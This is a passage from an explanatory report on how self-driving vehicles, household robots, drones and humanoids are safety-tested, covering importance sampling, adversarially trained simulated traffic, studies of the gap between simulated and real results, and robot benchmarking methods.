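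The search program chose the errors, so neither 94.6% nor nine in 300 is the truck's crash rate. To estimate that rate, engineers must correct for how much more often the test produced dangerous conditions than ordinary driving would.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes this correction by giving each failure a weight. Let p(x) be the probability that the conditions x arise in ordinary driving, and q(x) the probability that the tester chooses them. F(x) is 1 if the van fails and 0 if it doesn't. After n runs, the estimated probability of failure is

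P ≈ (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose 1% of real approaches to a stop sign involve snow, but the tester puts snow in half of the simulated runs. Each failure in snow then counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. If the van fails 50 times in 1,000 runs, always in snow, its estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.1%. This matches the true rate for a van that fails in 10% of snowy approaches and never otherwise.

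The savings are largest for rare failures. With random sampling, the standard error as a share of P is

√((1 − P)/(nP))

If one simulated run in a million fails, estimating that failure rate to within about 10% takes about 100 million runs, which would produce about 100 failures. At 30 seconds a run, roughly what each of Foresee's ten-second clips needed, one computer would take 95 years.

Now suppose the tester chooses conditions so that one run in ten fails, and every failure has the same weight. Each simulated failure then counts as 10⁻⁶/0.1, or one hundred-thousandth, of a failure. The relative standard error after n runs becomes √(9/n), which falls to 10% at 900 runs. The same computer would finish those runs in seven and a half hours.

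Real weights are never equal, because the tester would have to produce every kind of failure in exact proportion to its natural frequency, which requires knowing all the failures in advance. Suppose that 89 of the 90 failures have equal weights and the last, a common situation that the tester rarely chose, has a weight 100 times as large. That one run supplies more than half of the estimate, and the standard error rises from 10% to about 53%.

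A poor choice of q can also make the tester miss a whole type of failure. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that this makes the estimated failure probability wrong. For example, if the tester never includes low sun, more runs will not reveal a failure that depends on it, and the estimate will be too low.

Long drives make the weights more uneven, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at every step. A 30-second run at ten steps a second has 300 ratios. If each is 1.02, the final weight is about 380, and if each is 0.98, it is about 0.002. Tiny changes to how the other cars drive can therefore make the estimate useless.

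### Training traffic to cause trouble

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by having the simulated drivers behave like ordinary people nearly all the time. At selected moments, the car that poses the greatest danger may make a hostile move, such as cutting in, with a probability learned by a neural network. At every other step, p and q are equal, so the ratio is exactly 1.

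The researchers trained the network only on moments when a crash was possible, which in one comparison meant discarding 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on all the data learned nothing useful, as expected from the "curse of rarity".

| Test | Runs needed with ordinary traffic | Runs needed with trained traffic | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
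| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, American Center for Mobility | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, Mcity | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The target in each case was to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence for the motorway. The real car drove among virtual traffic. Nobody drove the 25 million laps used in the comparison.

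The first row also shows that unequal weights increase the number of runs needed. The trained traffic caused a crash in about one run in 311, compared with one in 6.3 million for ordinary traffic. If all those crashes had carried equal weight, about 9,300 runs would have been enough. The test needed 91,000, roughly ten times as many, but was still over 2,000 times faster than random sampling.

The track results are less reliable because 117 runs may have been too few to produce a type of crash that the trained traffic seldom provoked. If so, the calculated margin of error would not account for that type of crash.

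The study varied the road layout and the other vehicles, but not the weather. Feng and colleagues suggest that they could extend the method with data on other conditions. Adding snow would require measuring how often it covers a sign and how much of the sign it hides. Stickers have no stable rate to measure, as with the mileage formulas, so engineers can search for attacks that work but can't turn the results into a natural failure rate.

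### From a test method to an assessment

Members of the same group have since used the approach to assess Autoware.Universe, whose crash rate of about one every 330 miles was noted earlier. To make the simulated human drivers realistic, Liu, Wang and colleagues gave each a small chance of briefly overlooking a nearby vehicle. They then adjusted how often different errors occurred until the mix of crashes resembled real statistics. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Because the researchers tuned the errors to crash data, this match confirms that the tuning worked but doesn't show that the simulator can predict crashes in a new city.

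The assessment took about 3,500 laps of a virtual Mcity and 936 hours of running time. Liu, Wang and colleagues found a fault that nobody had thought to test for. When another car edged into a small roundabout, Autoware tried to plan a new path and got stuck, but only when the two cars were in particular relative positions. Autoware's developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it. In another case, Autoware stopped in a junction for a car facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights.

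The researchers also ran a set of fixed scenarios, and Autoware passed only 6 of 14. It hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases. Fixed scenarios reveal specific weaknesses like this, but *TeraSim* (2025) explains that they can't produce a crash rate because they don't occur in the same proportions as in real driving.

The estimated crash rate also depends on the simulated traffic. The 21 million runs that Feng and colleagues calculated for Mcity imply that their Autoware car would crash about once in 700,000 ordinary runs. That is far better than the one crash every 330 miles that another study estimated at the same site. The studies used different versions of Autoware and different traffic models, so the gap doesn't prove either estimate wrong. But an "unbiased" estimate is unbiased only relative to the simulated traffic, so a developer who quotes one should say what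 traffic was simulated.

### A real car meets virtual pedestrians

Mixed tests, including the vehicle-in-the-loop tests described earlier, put a real vehicle among virtual road users. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested a Lincoln running Autoware this way at Mcity. In one run, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but "hit" it. The collision caused no damage, so the Lincoln could start another lap.

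The virtual traffic can reach the car's software in two ways. The Michigan team gave the software a list of objects, which tests the car's decisions and its real brakes but not its ability to detect objects. Lambertenghi and colleagues inserted virtual objects into the camera images of their small car. For each pixel, their software compares the distance to the real scene with the distance to the virtual object and shows whichever is closer, so a virtual pedestrian can disappear behind a real lamp post. On a full-size van, the lidar and radar would need matching data, or the van's software might reject the pedestrian as a camera error.

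Real people can take part in simulations too. *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025) connected a real automated shuttle on a test bench to a person on a stationary bicycle. The shuttle's camera received a picture of the cyclist's gestures, and the cyclist saw the shuttle in a virtual street. Unlike a dummy on a platform, the cyclist could decide how to respond if the shuttle failed to slow down, with no danger of a collision. *Multisource human-in-the-loop digital twin testbed for connected and autonomous vehicles* (2026) goes further by putting physical cars, virtual cars and people in driving simulators into the same traffic.

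Mixed tests need a way to feed data into the vehicle, which is a problem for outside testers. When Liu, Wang and colleagues tested a Tesla, they treated its software as a black box, attached only a positioning device and used dummies on moving platforms. The Tesla passed all ten runs, five with an oncoming car turning left and five with a child crossing the road. This is encouraging, but the team managed far fewer runs with dummies than in simulation.

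### Simulating attacks

*MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that adds hostile conditions to simulated and mixed tests. Each test starts with a harmless scene in the CARLA simulator. A language model chooses a road user who could threaten the car, and the platform adds other vehicles whose movements make a collision more likely. Testers can also apply 23 digital attacks, which alter the sensor data directly, and ten physical ones, such as camouflage patterns on virtual objects. They can then run the test on real hardware or a real vehicle.

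MetAdv can also record a driver's brain activity, eye movements and decisions to take over. The researchers propose judging a system's robustness by how often drivers take over, but a nervous driver would make the software look worse, as in California's old disengagement reports. The paper lists cars from Tesla, Xiaomi, Xpeng and Luxeed as compatible but doesn't explain how the virtual attacks get into their locked software. The three-page demonstration includes no failure rates, so it shows what testers could do with such a platform but not how well any car withstands an attack.

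### What simulation removes, and what it leaves

| Method | Barriers it removes | Barriers that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Danger and road permits during the test | Someone must first record the drive on a real road |
| Physics-based simulation | Permits, track fees, waiting for weather, injuries | Access to the software, computing, modelling work |
| Neural reconstruction | The same, and much of the modelling work | A recorded drive, and limits on changing the route |
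| Generative world model | The need to have recorded the event | Access to a suitable model, and checks on what it invents |
| Mixed test | Danger to other road users, most dummies and their operators | A track, a vehicle, a safety driver and access to its data inputs |

Simulation's legal advantage is clearest for tests that alter the street. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Adversaries*, moved virtual bins, benches, trees and hydrants around Apollo's simulated car while following official placement rules. They found arrangements that made Apollo break 15 of the 24 traffic laws they could test. Usually the car hesitated or refused to proceed, but one group of bins overloaded its perception software, and the car treated a red light as green. On a public street, the team would have needed permission to move each object and a way to stop the car from driving through real red lights.

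The laws on signs and radio signals don't apply to simulated ones. A tester can put stickers on a virtual stop sign or give the software a false satellite position anywhere and at any time of year. No one has to consent to being near the vehicle.

Simulation also saves a great deal of time and money. The 34,416 simulated runs for Foresee took about nine days of computing. On a track, at 12 minutes a run, they would have taken 860 eight-hour days and cost about $7.4 million in Mcity fees, and the team would have had to repair the car after hundreds of collisions.

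Some of these savings can carry over to road tests. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) proposes planning test routes with more hazardous sections and correcting the results with importance weights. A developer could send the van to snowy towns and still estimate its failure rate for an average winter. This would reduce the miles needed, but the developer would still need permits, a safety driver and snowy weather.

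Testing in a simulator doesn't reduce the need to check that the simulator is realistic. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator misses a real fault, from false alarms, when it reports a failure that would not happen on the road. Engineers can often expose a false alarm by repeating the run on a track. False confidence is harder to detect because a simulated run with no failures gives them no reason to look further.

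Simulation doesn't give outsiders access to commercial systems either. Anyone can download the CARLA simulator and the Autoware driving software and look for failures, but they can't download Waymo's driving software.

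## How well do simulated results hold on real roads?

For the delivery van, false confidence means the simulated van stops at the snow-covered sign but the real one drives past it, and a false alarm means the reverse.

The van's quality partly determines which error is more common. Suppose a van fails in 1 of every 10,000 situations, and its simulator detects all of those failures but also reports a failure in 1 of every 1,000 situations the van would handle. A million simulated runs would produce 100 real failures and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 9% of the reported failures would be real. If the van failed in 1 of every 10 situations, more than 99% would be real. Researchers usually have to check simulators with open-source driving software. A simulator that does well in such a check may still produce mostly false alarms for a good commercial system.

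### Why simulators and roads disagree

Simulated sensor data are one source of error. Practitioners interviewed by Song and colleagues said that simulators get some materials and reflections wrong, and that simplified scenes leave out some objects. For the stop sign, the simulator would have to reproduce how wet snow reflects headlights and how the camera adjusts its exposure in response.

The simulated vehicle may also move differently from the real one. Lambertenghi and colleagues sent identical commands to their small car and its virtual copy. With the same throttle, the virtual car travelled 30% further. It also turned too tightly, with a radius 45% smaller than the real car's on left turns and 14% smaller on right turns. A developer who checked only right turns would have missed the larger error. The researchers suspect that the virtual car's steering had been calibrated on right turns.

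Simulated road users are harder to check because no formula describes how a nervous cyclist behaves. Liu and colleagues, who assessed Autoware at Mcity, name human behaviour and simulated sensor data as the two main sources of the gap between simulation and reality. Their track test avoided both problems by using virtual traffic and giving the software a list of objects instead of sensor data. They report that crashes on the track were consistent with those in simulation, but this mainly confirms that the car's simulated motion was realistic enough.

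Timing matters most when a result is close. Suppose a van approaching at 30 mph stops half a metre before the line in simulation. If the van's own computer took a twentieth of a second longer to respond than the one running the simulation, the van would cross the line on the road.

A simulator can give different results when the same test is repeated. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) ran one simulation 30 times with identical settings and got a range of results, even without simulated sensor noise. The paper identified two causes. The simulation's programs ran without a common clock, so small variations in computing time changed the outcome, and the program that calculated the car's steering and speed did not always return the same answer. Repeating a simulated test reveals this variation, but it can't correct an error that every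 run shares, such as unrealistic snow.

### Seven test cases at GoMentum

Fremont and colleagues made an early direct comparison between simulation and a full-size car. They built a virtual copy of the GoMentum track from lidar scans and photographs, and ran Apollo both in simulation and in a real Lincoln. In the test, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated.

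The team called a run unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, which leaves 0.4 metres between the bumper and the centre of a pedestrian directly ahead. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The team took seven cases to the track and drove 23 runs with a pedestrian dummy. The seven were chosen by their simulated results: two were unsafe, three were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two were comfortably safe.

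| Test case | Simulated minimum distance (m) | Minimum distances on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 | 2.06 (collision), 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
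| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

The simulator was right about 5 of the 8 runs it predicted to be unsafe and 14 of the 15 it predicted to be safe. The one run it wrongly predicted to be safe was a near miss in the third marginal case, where the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy instead of the simulated 5.85.

These numbers are too small to establish how reliable the simulator is. The 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 8 runs from roughly 24% to 91%, so false alarms could make up most of the predicted failures or very few of them. For 14 out of 15, the interval runs from 68% to almost 100%. These ranges are too narrow because they are calculated as if the runs were independent, but the eight "unsafe" runs repeat only two test cases. The five runs of the comfortably safe cases show only that such cases fail less than 45% of the time.

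Even if 93% of the cases that passed in simulation were also safe on the track, the simulator could still miss most of the real failures. If one in 15 of the roughly 1,268 cases that passed were unsafe on the track, the simulator would have missed about 85 failures and correctly identified only about 16 (five-eighths of the 26 or so it reported). This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since two-thirds of the "safe" track runs came from marginal cases.

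Part of the disagreement arose because the dummy's platform could not start automatically, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. To separate this problem from errors in the simulator, the researchers simulated the recorded conditions of four track runs five more times each. On a measure that combines position in metres and timing in seconds, the real drive still differed from its simulations by 5 to 11 at its worst point, while the identical simulations differed from each other by 1 to 4. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not fully model driving uphill.

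In four of the six unsafe runs, Apollo's planner switched back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. Small differences in timing could change its final choice, which may explain why the same test case produced both a near miss and a comfortable pass. In the other two, the software stopped detecting the pedestrian for at least a second or wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

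### One small car, four kinds of test

A 2025 experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues gives better evidence about what causes the gap between simulated and real results, though it used a small car. They ran matching tests in software simulation, with the vehicle in the loop, in mixed reality (virtual obstacles added to real sensor data), and entirely in the real world.

They tested an end-to-end driving network trained on nearly 180,000 real camera images and a modular driving system that detected obstacles with a lidar-like depth sensor, then planned a path around them. Each system had to stay in its lane and avoid two obstacles. The obstacles stood on straight sections in the easy layout, and on a bend and just after it in the hard one. The third layout was in an unfamiliar room with a busier background.

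| Driving system and layout | Failed runs, all real | Software simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
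| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

The simulator was too strict on the end-to-end network in one room and too lenient in another. In the hard layout, the network failed every simulated run but no real ones. In the new room, it passed every simulated run, but the real car left the lane every time. No fixed safety margin could correct both errors, because making the simulator stricter would help in the new room but make its results worse in the hard layout.

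The end-to-end network still failed all five runs in the hard layout when it drove a real car using simulated images, even though the real car removed nearly all the error in steering and braking. Adding virtual obstacles to real images gave the right result each time. On a standard scale of image similarity, where 1 means identical, the purely simulated pictures of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones and the mixed pictures scored 0.93. The simulated images were therefore much more likely to have caused the false alarms than the simulated motion was.

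The researchers could test the cause directly in the modular system by bypassing the depth sensor and giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs of the hard layout, so its four earlier failures had come from errors in detecting obstacles. The simulated sensor data had been too clean to reproduce these errors.

The number of runs was small here too. If the simulator made no difference, a split as extreme as five failures against none would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The probability is about 8% for four failures out of eight against none, and 10% for three out of three against none. The test with true obstacle positions makes the second result more convincing, but the new-room result needs more runs. The researchers acknowledge that their simulator's graphics were not fully photorealistic, so the gap may be smaller with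 an industrial simulator.

Mixed reality matched reality because most of each picture was real, which limits its use for the delivery van. To test a snow-covered sign this way on a summer day, engineers would have to draw the snow, which brings back the problem of simulated images. Virtual objects also became less accurate at a distance. With two obstacles 40 centimetres away, the virtual and real outlines overlapped by 75%, but at 160 centimetres they overlapped by 29%.

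### What 235 studies compared

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, published in October 2026, surveys peer-reviewed research since 2018. It covers 235 publications, selected from 4,195, that measured the reality gap or tried to reduce it. Of these, 132 measured the gap, including 76 that also tried to reduce it. The other 103 only proposed ways to reduce it.

Many of the studies did not compare simulation with a fully real drive. Only 55 used a reference in which the scene, the sensing and the vehicle's control were all real, and five of those used existing recordings instead of new experiments. Sixteen studies had no substantive evaluation, and 15 of these proposed a way to reduce the gap between simulation and reality without properly checking whether it worked. These figures cover only published research, and carmakers may have better comparisons that they keep private.

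The choice of measurements is a bigger weakness. The survey counts 107 studies that compared sensor data or object detection, but only 34 that reported safety outcomes such as collisions. A closer match between simulated and real images is useful only if it changes what the vehicle does, and that change affects the test result only if it turns a pass into a failure or the reverse. The survey argues that researchers need evidence for each of these steps. Images can become much more realistic without affecting the van's braking, but if the van stops close to the line, a slight delay can turn a pass into a failure.

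*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a test of three end-to-end driving systems on recorded street scenes rebuilt with 3D Gaussian splatting. When the systems only had to predict a path from fixed images, they did almost as well with the reconstructions as with the real images. When one of them drove through the reconstruction, so that each decision changed the next image, its error became significant as it predicted further ahead. Some of that error may come from the driving system rather than the images, but the fixed-image test would not have revealed it in either case.

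More realistic images can still help. *Cam2Sim* (2026) compares a driving system's real path with its paths in two simulations, one using ordinary images from the CARLA simulator and the other using images from a reconstruction of the real scene. The path in the reconstruction was closer to the real one. The researchers call the result preliminary, and a closer path does not guarantee that a simulated test will give the correct pass or fail result.

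The survey recommends that researchers run the same tests in simulation and reality and publish all four combinations of pass and fail, as the GoMentum results allow. This would show how often each error occurs. Researchers would still have to decide how to apply those error rates to conditions outside their tests. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, call the effect of a simulator's realism on safety claims an open question and offer an example of formal reasoning about it as a first step.

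### Why unusual conditions are the hardest to check

Someone has to drive past real snow-covered signs to find out whether simulated ones give correct results. The costs, laws and dangers that lead developers to use simulation also make the simulation hard to check. Simulations of ordinary lane-keeping are easy to check because any test drive supplies the data. Only 3 of the 235 studies in the survey used a rain, fog or spray chamber.

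Deliberate attacks are harder still to simulate. Whether a sticker fools a detector can depend on how a printer reproduces its colours, how sunlight falls on it and how the camera processes the image. A simulator that is realistic enough to test braking may still model all of these inaccurately. The published sign attacks that mostly failed on commercial cars show that an attack that works on one detector may not work on another, even with real stickers. A pattern that is harmless in simulation may still work on a real camera.

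A program that searches for failures makes this problem worse, because it can't distinguish the van's mistakes from the simulator's. Suppose the simulator underestimates tyre grip on slush at one speed. A search that is rewarded for every crash will keep returning to that speed and give the developer a long list of crashes that could not happen. If the simulator overestimates grip instead, the search will learn to avoid slush, including the situations in which a real van would crash.

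Ordinary accuracy checks can easily miss both errors. If snow-covered signs make up one test in a thousand, a simulator that gets all of them wrong and everything else right is still 99.9% accurate.

### Is it enough to rank the tests?

Developers can reasonably reply that the simulator's predictions don't have to be exact if it can pick out the cases most worth testing on a track, where the real van's behavior determines the final result.

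The GoMentum experiment supports this. The simulated distances were often wrong by several metres, but cases that failed in simulation failed on the track much more often (5 of 8 runs) than cases that passed in simulation (1 of 15). If the simulator's predictions were unrelated to the track results, a result at least this favourable would have less than a 1% chance, again treating the runs as independent. When only 2% of simulated cases fail, choosing track tests from those failures is better than choosing them at random.

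Nobody tests the lowest-ranked cases on the track, so failures that the simulator misses can go unnoticed. The end-to-end network passed every simulated run in the new room, so a developer who relied on the simulator would have had no reason to choose that room for a real test. Similarly, a simulator that doesn't model mud on the lens will rank a muddy camera no higher than a clean one.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a ranking can fail, although it compared simple simulators with detailed ones instead of with real roads. In the tests of Autoware Mini, a small version of Autoware, the simple simulator gave the software the true positions of obstacles and used a basic model of the car's motion, while the detailed one added lidar and more realistic physics. The two agreed on 78.5% of scenarios. A similar pair of simulators agreed on 62.3% for a second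 driving system, FrenetiX. Most of this agreement was on safe runs, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios.

Searching with the simple simulator alone could be almost useless. In one test, a slower car cut in front of the automated one. The search with the simple simulator ran about 612 cases on average in two and a half hours, but none of the failures it found also occurred in the detailed simulator. Searching with the detailed simulator covered only about 320 cases in the same time but found 129 failures.

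Sorokin and colleagues then trained a program to predict when the two simulators would agree, and used the simple one only in those cases. This combination found about twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone. The researchers also ran the detailed simulator on a sample of cases that had been tested only in the simple one and had passed. In the emergency-braking test, 20% of these cases failed, and with FrenetiX, 16% did. That error rate is acceptable for a developer looking for bugs to fix, but not for one who wants to claim that everything left untested is safe. The difference between a detailed simulator and a real street could be larger or smaller than the difference between two simulators.

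A developer can reduce this risk by track-testing a random sample of the scenarios that the vehicle passed in simulation, as well as those it failed. If 5% of the simulated passes would fail in reality, 59 randomly chosen runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). At 12 minutes a run, that takes about 12 hours, or two days at Mcity for around $17,000 in track fees. But this check covers only conditions that the track can reproduce, such as wet roads and dummy pedestrians, so the developer would still have to wait for a snowstorm to test in one.

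### Correcting a simulator with real drives

Some developers want an estimate of average performance instead of a list of failures. For them, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, propose using a few real drives to correct a large number of simulated ones. The developer first measures something, such as the shortest time to collision, in both the real drives and simulated versions of the same situations. The corrected estimate is

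real average + β × (average of the additional simulated runs − average of the matched simulated runs)

β depends on how closely the simulated and real results are correlated. If the matched situations happened to be easier than usual, the term in brackets reflects this and the formula adjusts the real average to compensate. A constant error in the simulator does not affect the result, because the subtraction removes it.

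How much simulation can reduce real driving depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated results. With a very large number of simulated runs, the developer needs 1 − ρ² times as many real drives as it would without simulation to get the same precision. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce 100 real drives to 19, and a correlation of 0.5 would reduce them to 75. The pass and fail results at GoMentum have a correlation of about 0.61, which would reduce 100 drives to 63. The researchers there chose their cases deliberately, so the correlation in ordinary driving could be quite different.

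This method is least useful for rare failures. If the van completes all 100 matched drives without a crash, the real results don't vary, so there is no correlation to calculate. Luo and colleagues say that rare extremes and known types of failure need separate tests.

The correction can go out of date, just as test miles driven with older software can. A new camera, a retrained network or a simulator update may change how closely simulated and real results match. The survey recommends research into which comparisons remain valid after a given change. Until developers know that, they need at least a few new real drives for any condition the change could affect, and the drives for the snow-covered sign have to wait for winter.

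## How are robots, drones and surgical systems tested?

Engineers know what a self-driving delivery van should do at a stop sign because the sign means the same thing on every street. A household robot has no such fixed task. Its owner may ask it to clear a table that holds a wet glass one day and a lit candle the next. Drones and surgical robots have narrower jobs, but their failures can injure people, since a drone can fall on someone below and a surgical robot works inside a patient's body.

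| Machine | Where early tests take place | US permission for tests among people | Hardest part of a robustness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot | A fenced cell | Usually none, but the employer must keep workers safe | Each new use needs its own safety check |
| Household robot | A laboratory or mock kitchen | Usually none | Endless variety, and a person to reset each scene |
| Delivery robot | Private paths | City or state permission in many places | Pedestrians who have not agreed to take part |
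| Drone | Indoors or over empty land | Federal limits, with waivers | Flights in fog or far from the pilot |
| Surgical robot | Models, animal tissue and live animals | Federal and ethics-board approval, and the patient's consent | Few patients, each with a different body |

### Someone has to reset the kitchen

To find out how often a robot drops a wet glass, someone has to wet the glass, put it in place, start the robot, judge the result and clear up. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) points out that even carefully standardised robot benchmarks need a person to prepare the scene before every run.

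Most studies therefore use a few fixed tasks. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure with 17 tasks and 44 runs for each policy, the software that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *RoboArena* itself spread its tests across seven universities, all using the same type of robot arm. An evaluator chose any scene and task, ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which, scored each from 0 to 100 and recorded which did better.

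The usual way to turn such comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a score θ:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θA − θB)))

A policy that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of their comparisons. The model assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions, which isn't true when evaluators choose their own tasks. If a task is so hard that both policies fail completely, evaluators learn little about either. Atreya and colleagues therefore had their model estimate task difficulty as well.

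The evaluators made 612 pairwise comparisons. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The pairwise ranking matched the ranking from all the runs better than the conventional tests did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. This check somewhat favours the new method, because the pairwise ranking and the ranking from all the runs came from the same tasks and scenes, while the conventional tests used different ones.

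Letting evaluators choose the scene adds variety, but it makes the cause of a failure harder to find. Robustness tests often need to change one condition at a time, such as the camera angle, and Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that their design is poorly suited to this. A ranking also can't show whether the best policy is safe. The team handled safety separately by having a trained evaluator try each new policy and stop the arm if it was about to cause damage, much as a safety driver would.

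*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to four types of robot and eight AI systems. The team made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories, in the six weeks to 28 October 2026. They argue that tests run by students and volunteers are hard to sustain, so they hired up to 30 full-time operators. Each comparison takes two runs, so if all 30 worked every day, each did about nine comparison runs a day. They also ran a second set of tests, in which the AI systems first learned from 100 demonstrations of each task.

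General-purpose AI models did about as well as policies built for robots, but neither completed everyday tasks reliably. A humanoid robot finished none of its five tasks, and its average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2% depending on the policy. The policies' rankings also changed from one type of robot to another, with agreement of 0.24 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). A developer who moves tested software to a different robot therefore has to test it again.

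Ranking policies takes far fewer runs than showing that a failure is rare. To show with 95% confidence that the robot drops a wet glass less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs 2,995 attempts in which it never drops the glass. At nine runs a day, one operator would need about 333 days.

Robots can do some of this work themselves. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that one automated test cell completed about 850 runs a day of a drawer task and needed human help only three times in 24 hours. Its results correlated closely with those of tests run by people (r = 0.942, where 1 is a perfect match). *AutoEval* (2025) describes a system of this kind, in which the robot learns to reset the scene and a program judges success. The robot and the program both make mistakes, but a person can check 50 recorded runs in one or two minutes, so checking 850 would take about half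 an hour at most. The method works for a drawer because the robot can close what it has opened, but it doesn't work when a test breaks something the robot can't repair, such as a glass.

### Testing inside a generated video

Google DeepMind has tried to test robot policies without a physical scene. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes how the company further trained Veo 2, a video-generation model, on recordings of robots. The result is a generative world model, like Waymo's for cars, that predicts what the robot's four cameras would record as the policy moves its arms. Each test lasts eight seconds, and a person then watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

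The researchers compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real runs, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks for a two-armed robot. In ordinary scenes, the simulator ranked the policies accurately. The researchers then changed the scenes with an image editor and recreated the changes on real tables. For one policy, the simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to pick up would harm performance most, a coloured cloth in the background less, and a soft toy nearby least. Predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.86. If that figure is based only on the four kinds of change tested (counting small and large toys separately), a correlation at least as strong would arise by chance 14% of the time.

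The simulator's predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. Other learned simulators make the opposite error. Both simulators tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tended to make tasks easier than they really were. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that an existing model sometimes showed a completed task after the robot had failed to grasp the object, most noticeably for weak policies. The paper's fitted line implies that a policy that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. This was checked against a conventional simulator, not real robots. As with driving simulators, developers need real-world runs to find out whether their own simulator overestimates or underestimates success.

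Agreement between simulated and real results has improved in 2026. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.877, based on 20 real and 50 simulated runs for each policy. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies from the RoboArena ranking, each tested in the same 90 sessions. However, the simulator in the second paper predicted outcomes from each policy's sequence of movements. If those movements came from the real sessions, as seems likely, someone had to run the robot before the simulator could evaluate the policy.

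Even a correlation of 0.983 is weak evidence about safety, because a dangerous grip that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would barely affect the success rate.

The strongest case for learned simulators is that they allow tests that nobody should stage with a real person. The DeepMind team generated scenes containing hazards and looked for dangerous behaviour. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still on the keyboard. The researchers recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. They report no rate for such failures, and their simulator sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere. Because of the eight-second limit, a robot that left a plastic bowl on a hot stove would probably pass.

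### A robot that falls over when switched off

Any physical test needs a way to stop the machine. An industrial arm has an emergency stop that cuts its power, and brakes then hold it still, but a humanoid whose power was cut in mid-step would fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui et al., 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap": safety standards treat a machine without power as safe, but a walking robot has to keep balancing to be safe.

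Researchers at Siemens built a 3 by 1.5 metre test cell for a small humanoid robot that picks up and puts down a one-inch cube. If someone crosses a light beam at the open side, a safety controller signals the robot to stop and stand still. Engineers can certify the beam and the controller with existing methods because they know how often such parts fail. They have no failure rate for the robot's response, which depends on its balancing software and an ordinary computer.

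If engineers spill oil on the floor to see whether a robot keeps its balance, their emergency stop relies on software that may fail because of the oil. They can keep people out of reach or hang the robot from an overhead frame, but a frame that catches the robot may also steady it during the test.

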